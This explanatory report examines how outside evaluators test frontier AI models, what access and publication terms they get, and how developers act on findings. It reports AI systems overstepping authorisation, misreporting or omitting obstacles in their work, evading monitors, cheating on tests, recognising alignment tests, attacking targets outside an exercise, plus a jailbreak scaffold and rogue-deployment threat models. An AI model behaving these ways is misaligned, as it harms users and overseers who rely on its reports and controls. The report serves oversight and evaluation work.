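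METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them, so its conclusions are only as reliable as the answers. The checklist is still better than no disclosure, because it commits the company to specific claims that others can show were false if they later find contrary evidence.

The public did not see everything METR had received about GPT-5. METR's Lucas Sato said the redactions covered further details and specific wording from the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about the interim report. He said that none of them affected the conclusions. That is credible, but without the wording of the assurances, readers will find it harder to judge how much OpenAI had promised.

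In 2025, METR could also argue that the models were too weak to pose the two dangers it was studying: AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, and AI that acquires and defends the resources to operate independently of people. METR extended its trend from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and estimated that, in the worst case, OpenAI's models would reach a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It believed that even 20 hours would be too low for either danger. The later estimate for GPT-5.4 was 6 hours, well below the worst case, but including cheating raised it to 13 hours, close to the worst case.

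This argument no longer worked for Sol, because even METR's standard method gave an interval that extended to 40 hours, twice the level METR had considered safely low. METR had to reach a conclusion about Sol without a measurement it was willing to use, such as the one GPT-5's checklist had supported.

### What the other evaluators test and publish

UK AISI tests the widest range of risks among these organisations, including hacking, sabotage and safeguards. In its test of GPT-5.5's safeguards, AISI's experts found the universal jailbreak and then used Codex to build a custom scaffold for it. The scaffold inserted the jailbreak into the conversation, kept it there when the safeguards blocked a request, and reused it for the next malicious request in the set OpenAI had supplied. Testing only with hand-typed prompts could have underestimated what an organised attacker would achieve.

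AISI publishes many of its results itself, with enough detail to show their limits. In one of its simulated network attacks, for instance, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, an effect that a developer's summary with only one score would not show.

Less detail is available about CAISI's work. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it gave the American institute early versions of o3 to test for hacking and biological capabilities. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits CAISI and UK AISI with work on capabilities and biological safeguards that led to concrete improvements. OpenAI also provided the account of how CAISI took over ChatGPT Agent. These reports show that CAISI can find serious flaws, but they give little basis for judging how thoroughly it searched or what it left untested.

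Governments are trying to make their testing methods more consistent. Britain and the United States belong to a ten-member network that began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, it concentrates on the science of measurement, and its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) offers guidance to outside evaluators. Shared methods would make results from different countries easier to compare, but they wouldn't give evaluators more time with a model.

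Apollo Research tests whether models scheme, which includes deceiving people, sabotaging work and deliberately underperforming. It tested GPT-5.5 by telling the model, in effect, that a high score might lead the company to remove its knowledge or block its release. The model still scored 100% on two versions of a question test and 99.6% on a related task. But in 52% of these samples, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised a test of its alignment, compared with none in the comparison runs. It apparently recognised the test often enough that its good scores are weak evidence of what it would do in a situation it believed was real. OpenAI summarises Apollo's findings in its system cards, and Apollo publishes some reports separately.

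SecureBio publishes some of the most detailed accounts. Its reports describe which versions it tested, for how long and with which tools, and sometimes acknowledge gaps in the testing. In its report on GPT-5.5, SecureBio says that it did not systematically test how well the safeguards resisted jailbreaks, and that simple prompt changes could sometimes weaken the model's refusals. SecureBio was therefore uncertain whether a highly motivated user could get past the safeguards.

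SecureBio keeps a separate set of test questions that it shares with nobody, and gives developers only overall scores so that they can't train a model to pass particular questions. If a model does much better on the ordinary questions than on the secret ones, it may have seen the ordinary ones in training. The secrecy makes the results harder for outsiders to reproduce, but publishing every question would soon make the test useless.

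### Money, access and independence

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, either directly or in credits for using its models, and says that payment never depends on the results. Some assessors, including METR, decline the money. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI among the companies that have provided free access and tokens. SecureBio sometimes asks for-profit firms to cover its costs and discloses in each public report whether it received funding.

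Fixed payment removes an obvious reason to give a favourable verdict, but an evaluator may still want to be invited back. METR's public list has 15 model evaluation reports. It produced 12 in partnership with developers and the other three, on models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, without any company involvement. If American developers stopped cooperating, METR could still test their models after release, but it would lose access to the helpful-only versions and raw chains of thought, and its findings would come too late to influence the launch.

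Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. If evaluators refuse to test a model on those terms, the company may release it without their test. He favours laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they should be.

Public funding can reduce the financial pressure. SecureBio belongs to a consortium that won a contract to help the European Commission assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from AI. Over three years, SecureBio will supply existing tests, build new ones and compare models with human experts. The contract gives SecureBio a source of income besides the developers.

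Developers can also influence the method. OpenAI asks evaluators to run at least one baseline test of its models through Codex, because a poor scaffold can hide a model's abilities. This is good advice as a minimum, but an evaluator that used only Codex would have seriously underestimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR's preliminary estimate of the model's time horizon was less than an hour with Codex, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes when METR used its own scaffold.

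Evaluators usually reply that disclosure lets readers judge these pressures. METR describes its free access and OpenAI's power over its post, and SecureBio publishes its rules and its conflicts of interest. Such disclosure is better than asking for trust, but it is not yet normal practice. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, told NPR that transparency is "quite poor overall right now", although he considers evaluation results among the industry's best evidence on safety.

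Developers also have reasons to limit evaluators' access. Someone who stole a helpful-only version of a model or a list of working jailbreaks from an evaluator could use them in an attack, as could a dishonest evaluator. Evaluators that work for several companies might also accidentally pass technical knowledge between them. Charnock and colleagues recommend accounts that expire automatically, access only to what each person needs, records of what testers do and, for the most sensitive material, secure rooms at the developer's offices. These precautions address much of the objection to deeper access, but they require money and staff that a small nonprofit may not have.

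Evaluators also need to contain the models they test. In the July 2026 incident at UK AISI, models acted against real people and organisations from inside the institute's hacking challenge. The harm came through the tools and internet access the models had for the test, so keeping their weights on the developer's servers would not have prevented it.

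## Assessors working inside the company

Outside evaluators have usually received a model's final checkpoint shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing at that point is not enough. A model can do serious harm while only the company's own staff are using it, the danger often depends as much on the company's procedures as on the model, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Apollo concludes that meaningful outside testing requires evaluators embedded in the company with the same access as an employee. Apollo was working to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it had something to gain from this conclusion, but its reasons should still be judged on their merits.

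### The case against testing only the final checkpoint

The July attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence that harm can occur before release. Apollo argues that testing a final checkpoint could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo also warns that a misaligned model might run copies of itself without permission or corrupt the training of its successor. Both risks are hypothetical, but a test at launch would come too late to prevent either.

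Outsiders may also wait a long time for a launch. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. Employees were already using the company's most capable internal model. An evaluator who sees only launch candidates can't examine such a model until employees have used it for some time, and can't examine it at all if the company never releases it.

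The risk a model poses depends partly on the procedures of the company using it. If two companies run the same model, and one lets it change important code unsupervised while the other has a person approve each change, the first is taking a much greater risk, but a test of the model gives both the same score. An outside evaluator can learn about these procedures from the company's written description, but an evaluator working inside the company can find out whether employees follow them.

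Evaluation awareness is a weaker reason for embedding evaluators, because a model can recognise an insider's test as easily as an outsider's. Embedding helps if it gives evaluators something other than tests to study, such as records of the model's real work. Evaluators inside the company may also be able to compare checkpoints from different stages of training to see when a behaviour first appeared.

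Short tests before release are still worth keeping. Most people who want to misuse a model can't until it is released, and a developer may change its safeguards until then, so someone has to attack the final version of the safeguards. Even a short test can lead to a repair, as AISI's test of GPT-5.5 did. Outsiders can also give the same test to models from several companies and compare the results, which is harder for embedded evaluators because they work under different terms at each company. Short tests also produce evidence that other kinds of assessment depend on, as METR found when it began to review companies' written arguments.

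### Reviewing a company's written argument

A reviewer of a risk report judges whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusion. METR did this in 2025 for Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees, which added to what METR already knew from testing Claude models.

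A May 2026 review by METR was more critical, finding that one section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had argued there that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field was very low.

Several of METR's objections concerned an internal survey about how staff used the model. The sample was too small, and the questions were poorly framed and not detailed enough. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. When Anthropic summarised the results, it counted one missing answer as a no. METR also found that the argument itself overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it.

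METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It also considered evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

METR published two versions of this review, one of the report as first received and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and recommended that readers use the first. That was a good choice, because a reader who saw only the second would not learn how weak the original argument had been. Anthropic's report relied substantially on nonpublic evidence, but according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

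A later review shows what readers can learn when an outsider sees the private version. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 stated that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less certainty, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

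Anthropic's public sentence matched its central estimate, so it was not false, but it left out the company's doubt about a number close to one of its own thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review appeared on 5 November, almost four months after the date it assessed.

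### Assessing four companies at once

A review of a risk report starts from the company's own argument, but METR wanted to form an independent view of each company's risk. It planned to assess whole companies periodically and combine the results into a report on the industry (METR, 2025). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the first such report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026.

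Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and answered questions about how it used and supervised AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which covers 16 February to 16 March.

METR examined the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which a group of AI agents runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It grouped the evidence under means (what the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether an attempt could get past the company's protections). METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had all three to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would be hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months and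 tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements that required METR to submit some of its evaluation reports for approval. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response to their comments.

But companies could also avoid bad publicity by leaving the pilot. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could read its private report and withdraw without METR disclosing that it had taken part. METR gives no sign that any company did this, but if the companies with the worst results are the most likely to leave, a report based on those that stay will make the industry look safer than it is.

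The companies could also redact or anonymise their information, and METR mentioned this only where it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. It admits that needing good relations with the companies affected which redactions it challenged. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR's openness about these choices is useful, but the choices mean that readers can't use the report to decide which of the four companies is safest.

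### The terms for embedded evaluators

Outsiders had worked briefly inside OpenAI before it agreed to embed anyone. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit went to the company to investigate. Mother Jones reports that they had two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers.

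Anthropic committed in September to evaluators who would stay longer. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about its release and speak directly to employees. They can also report incidents and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

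The companies and the evaluators therefore had to negotiate. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic later became more open in the talks. On 14 October, METR publicly proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. The next day, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access".

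Anthropic has three tiers of access, and new partners get less access and less freedom to publish until they have shown they can keep secrets and do the work. OpenAI made a separate agreement with each of its four assessors, which it announced on 16 November. Two of them have not done this kind of work with the company before: Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI models, and Goodfire, a firm that specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal activity. The table compares the main terms.

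| Arrangement | Team and duration | Systems and staff open to it | Redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Review of one chapter of a risk report | What Anthropic grants for a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Anthropic, second tier | No evaluator named at the October announcement | More information than the first tier | Publishes without approval; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can object publicly |
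| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Six people | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can use; staff may share information as they would with a colleague | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can object publicly |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Code, data, training records and intermediate checkpoints relevant to agreed claims; employees chosen by OpenAI | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not because it is unfavourable |
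| OpenAI and METR | First phase covers one training run | Checkpoints and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Publishes after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and past transcripts; researchers approved by OpenAI | Controls its own report, subject to redactions; no results on internal-only models |
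| OpenAI and Goodfire | Interpretability researchers | Internal activity of models, including during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; also publishes some findings |

Even METR's access at Anthropic excludes customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries that the design could leak because evaluators may also work for its competitors, although it tries to share such details when there is a strong enough reason. METR must also keep the team's work separate from its staff who work with Anthropic on other projects.

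Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. One large difference is that a bank can't choose its examiner or ask it to leave. Anthropic invited METR voluntarily, and both Anthropic and OpenAI choose their assessors.

OpenAI's agreements are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says its team will study whether models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors. The team will look for signs that training rewards such behaviour, that tests can provoke it and that it occurs in internal use, and will ask whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The answers depend on training records that an outside tester would not normally see. These will include the model's reasoning and the rewards it received, according to UA.News' *OpenAI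 to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property.

Apollo has also agreed not to publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, according to terms quoted by thezvi. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from misunderstandings and gossip, but it also gives the company a say over evidence that might embarrass it. Apollo's right to report a refusal makes that power harder to abuse.

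Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a different safeguard, in which Transluce will report its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. It can't publish results on internal-only models, so the public won't see its results for the models that a test at launch would miss. It will, however, tell the public what access it requested and which requests OpenAI declined.

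### OpenAI's pledge and its critics

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Critics quickly pointed out that the November agreements offered much less. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report, includes her comments and also says that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that person.

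This rule could deter employees with bad news, who have the most reason to speak privately. OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may make other employees more cautious about what they tell an assessor.

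All three researchers regard the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators in that investigation. He called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assignment was narrower than METR had proposed.

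OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

The critics are right that OpenAI fell short of Altman's pledge. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The absence of an industry standard does not explain the shortfall, because Altman had set a standard himself, and Anthropic had given METR access close to that standard a month earlier. Narrow assessments can still be valuable. METR can set its own priorities within OpenAI's largest training run and look for failures that the company missed, and few outsiders have been able to study a model at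 that stage. OpenAI also plans a broader assessment with Transluce in early 2027, which will include how test results affect release decisions.

Anthropic has given evaluators more access, but it pays Accenture directly for the first phase of their partnership, even though it says evaluators should not depend on it financially. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce, like METR, avoids this problem by accepting no payment for its assessment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs.

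METR refuses payment, but some people still doubt its independence. Clubic reports that critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, consider METR too close to Anthropic because both have ties to the AI safety movement. Shared beliefs could make an evaluator too ready to accept a company's reasoning, but METR told Anthropic in May that the company's evidence was inadequate.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

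METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is its most detailed report from inside a company so far. It examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, and is a useful test of what deep access can achieve. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said that the work was separate from the new embedded programme and had begun well before it.

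METR's assessment of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR conducted about 15 interviews and studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency, computing use, staff numbers and internal surveys. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models and worked only from records and interviews, so the assessment could not replace a test of how those models behave.

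METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Most, but not all, of the METR team agreed with the central estimate.

The main public evidence for the estimate is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa points out that the interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about the spread of task difficulty, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well.

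METR got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included models from all developers. To explain the difference, it suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The index alone therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic's progress has sped up slightly or more than doubled. METR also used other evidence to reach its estimate.

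Some of that other evidence came from informal Slack polls, in which employees said the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive, on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up experiments 12 times as fast may still have to wait for them to run. METR was more confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It attributed most of the current speed-up to AI but thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

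Deep access provided scores from unreleased models, which strengthened the case for a lasting acceleration. thezvi explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including these scores raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that someone who looked only at public models could still attribute the data to a single jump when Mythos arrived. The length of the assessment also mattered. METR looked for bottlenecks, such as shortages of data or computing power, that might stop progress from accelerating further over the next 12 months. It found no evidence of significant ones, but it changed its mind several times as it received more detailed information, so an evaluator who left after a week might have reported whichever answer it held at the time.

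Readers of the public report see much less than METR did. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions, state that Anthropic had redacted evidence and identify which findings depended on it. METR also included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. But some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid, and METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

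Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. McCandlish accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show rivals how to achieve it and so increase the risk METR was worried about. This is a serious argument, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial advantage, and readers can't tell how many they would accept on safety grounds alone.

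The missing evidence might not have been conclusive. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to combine it. But other experts could have tried, and they might have found mistakes that METR and Anthropic both missed.

Others could check the work even if the full report isn't published. thezvi suggests that Congress demand the report. A government institute with suitable security could also read it and say publicly whether the evidence supports METR's estimate. OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce is a partial step toward such outside checking, but the committee that will receive the complete findings is part of the OpenAI Foundation's own board.

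Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November report. The terms for the METR team now working inside the company limit redactions to narrow categories agreed in advance and let METR object publicly. But if one of those categories covers information that could help competitors, Anthropic could still make many of the same redactions.

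## From test results to a release decision

The company decides whether to release a model, however much access an evaluator has, and it seldom bases that decision on a single score. Patricia Paskov, director of standards at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, described to NPR a cycle in which developers test a model, fix what they find and test again before they decide. The teams that train the model and build its safeguards are therefore usually the first to act on a result, and the people who approve the launch see what remains after the fixes.

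Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on severe risks and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, makes the decision, and outside evaluators have no vote. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process and can reverse the decision.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes don't make clear who has the authority to decide, and sometimes lack numerical thresholds and truly independent audits. If a framework doesn't name a decision-maker, no specific person has to explain why the company disregarded a warning.

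### What a crossed threshold triggers

A developer can normally still release a model that crosses a threshold, but it can no longer argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous and has to show that its safeguards are good enough. The developer then has five main options, which it can combine.

| Option | When it makes sense | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Release with existing safeguards | The protections already cover what the model can do | An ability the tests missed reaches everyone at once |
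| Add safeguards and test again | The danger comes mostly from misuse, which refusals and filters can block | Attackers keep looking for gaps, and honest users meet more refusals |
| Restrict access | A small group, such as security staff, has a good use for a dangerous ability | The developer has to choose trustworthy users and protect their accounts |
| Delay | The evidence is incomplete or the safeguards are unfinished | Employees may go on using the model in the meantime |
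| Cancel | The fault is in the model's own behaviour | The same fault can return in the next model |

Developers are wary of promising delays in advance. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy weakened the company's commitments to pause, and the Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to reverse that change.

### The decision to release GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI tightened security around Astra before it was sure how well the model could hack. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. It paused some internal work, limited the model's access to networks and tools, and monitored every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing. OpenAI announced 25 days later that the model did meet the threshold. If it had waited for that confirmation before tightening security, its staff would have spent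 those weeks working with a Critical model under weaker controls.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the delay might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability. Anthropic had earlier limited Claude Mythos to selected organisations, but that restricted who could use the model.

The slowdown also affected other models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited both the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra as reasons to strengthen safeguards throughout training. The company stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks to secure the systems it runs on. The delay was longer for larger runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts. These runs were meant to produce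 future versions of Astra, and OpenAI restarted the main one on 28 August, six days before Astra's release.

The evidence for the Critical level came from benchmarks and an expert-led assessment. Astra scored 100% on the hacking benchmark ExploitBench. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious browser flaws that had become public between June and August. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In the expert-led assessment, it combined several unknown flaws in a well-protected operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. Because these targets were hard, the Critical designation is easier to accept than most judgements about thresholds.

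OpenAI then had to guard against criminals using Astra for attacks and against Astra attacking something on its own initiative. To hinder criminals, it trained the model to refuse more reliably. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI relied on filters and account checks to stop the rest. It gave Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The restriction covered only those functions, and paying ChatGPT subscribers were to receive the model itself within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

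OpenAI relied on training and on monitors that can stop a task to guard against unauthorised actions by the model. These protections also interrupt legitimate work. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), when a monitor flags an action, ChatGPT users may have to review it, while a task running through OpenAI's API stops.

OpenAI concluded that these safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Its case is stronger for misuse, where a criminal without access to the advanced functions has to defeat several protections, than for the model's own conduct. On release day, OpenAI acknowledged that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors, which were the second layer of defence against harmful conduct by the model. It said this had happened mainly when testers told the model to do so, and that Astra broke restrictions less often than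 Sol. OpenAI also knew by then that Astra had attacked targets outside the exercise in UK AISI's simulation. On this evidence, a cautious decision-maker could have either released the model or asked for better monitoring first.

Almost everything known about the decision comes from OpenAI's own posts and briefings. The company set the threshold, ran most of the tests, designed the safeguards and judged them sufficient.

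### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI cancelled the launch of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company has said little about why. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it told users what it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) attributes the same explanation to OpenAI.

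Most of the remaining detail comes from the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story on 28 September. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* relays the Journal's report that the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and misreported what it had or hadn't done. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the article does not name. Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model, so with the release cancelled, outsiders can't tell what standard GPT-6.1 had to meet or how far it fell short.

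The fault may have been a side effect of an improvement. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off. OpenAI wanted the model to stop giving up when a task became difficult, and Mint's account suggests the trade-off was that a more persistent model may also keep going when it should stop and ask.

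OpenAI released a model that could break into well-protected systems, then held back another whose reported faults were overstepping instructions and describing its work inaccurately. It can use filters and restricted access to keep a dangerous ability away from most customers. But a tendency to exceed instructions affects every customer who gives the model a long task, and it is hardest to control in the work people supervise least. The natural remedy is more training, which means waiting for a later model.

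OpenAI cancelled the launch one day before its annual developer conference, when a new model would have been especially welcome. This is good evidence that an internal test can stop a launch. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would hold back a model that customers loved and that endangered only other people, because this model misreported its work, which customers don't want either.

OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted by thezvi, reports mixed test results. GPT-6.2 performed about as well as the original Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also resisted jailbreaks less well, so OpenAI adjusted its refusals. In some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought.

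Leaving out known obstacles seems similar to one of the faults for which OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1. OpenAI may have reduced the problem to an acceptable level, or it may have accepted more of it the second time. Telling which would require GPT-6.1's scores on the same tests. An outside result from December is somewhat reassuring. On Gray Swan's public tracker, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios, the lowest of any model covered, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, cheated at a rate of 4.1%. But a model can do its work without cheating and still describe it inaccurately to the user.

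GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released publicly at its High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI responded with more monitoring and further alignment checks, as it had for Astra's hacking ability, and released the model.

### Whether developers act on outside findings

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 in response to its own tests. It is harder to find out how often developers act on outsiders' findings. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (18 November 2026), by Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler, is a systematic attempt to count such cases.

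The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models and classified 211 as adverse. An adverse finding had to be empirical, concern an identifiable model or developer, and describe something that could be a credible safety hazard under the developers' own public safety frameworks. This was a good choice of standard, because a company can't easily dismiss one that the industry wrote. The other 909 findings were not adverse by this definition, so the study does not suggest that most evaluations uncover a danger.

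The researchers next applied their preset criteria for significant risk, which 179 findings met. For each, they looked for a specific and proportionate response from the company. A response counted if the company had publicly documented a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and had explicitly attributed it to the finding. They found a qualifying response for 25 findings and none for the other 154 (86.0%).

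| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All findings, from 449 reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of these, findings without a specific, attributed public response | 154 (86.0%) |

Suppose an institute reports that a certain jailbreak defeats a model's biology filter. An announcement that the developer has retrained the filter because of the report counts, but a general statement that it is always improving its safeguards does not, even if it did retrain the filter.

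The 86% therefore measures missing public evidence, and some of the companies concerned had probably acted. A developer may fix a flaw quietly because describing the repair would help attackers. It may correct the problem in its next model without mentioning who found it, or may have already found the problem itself. Confidentiality agreements can also keep both the finding and the fix secret. Belfer Center researchers conclude only that there is limited public evidence of consistent responses that outsiders can attribute and verify.

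Even if companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, 77 of the 179 (43%) would still have had no proper response. Nobody knows whether half is a reasonable guess. The companies could settle the question with little effort by publishing a list of the findings they received and what they did about each.

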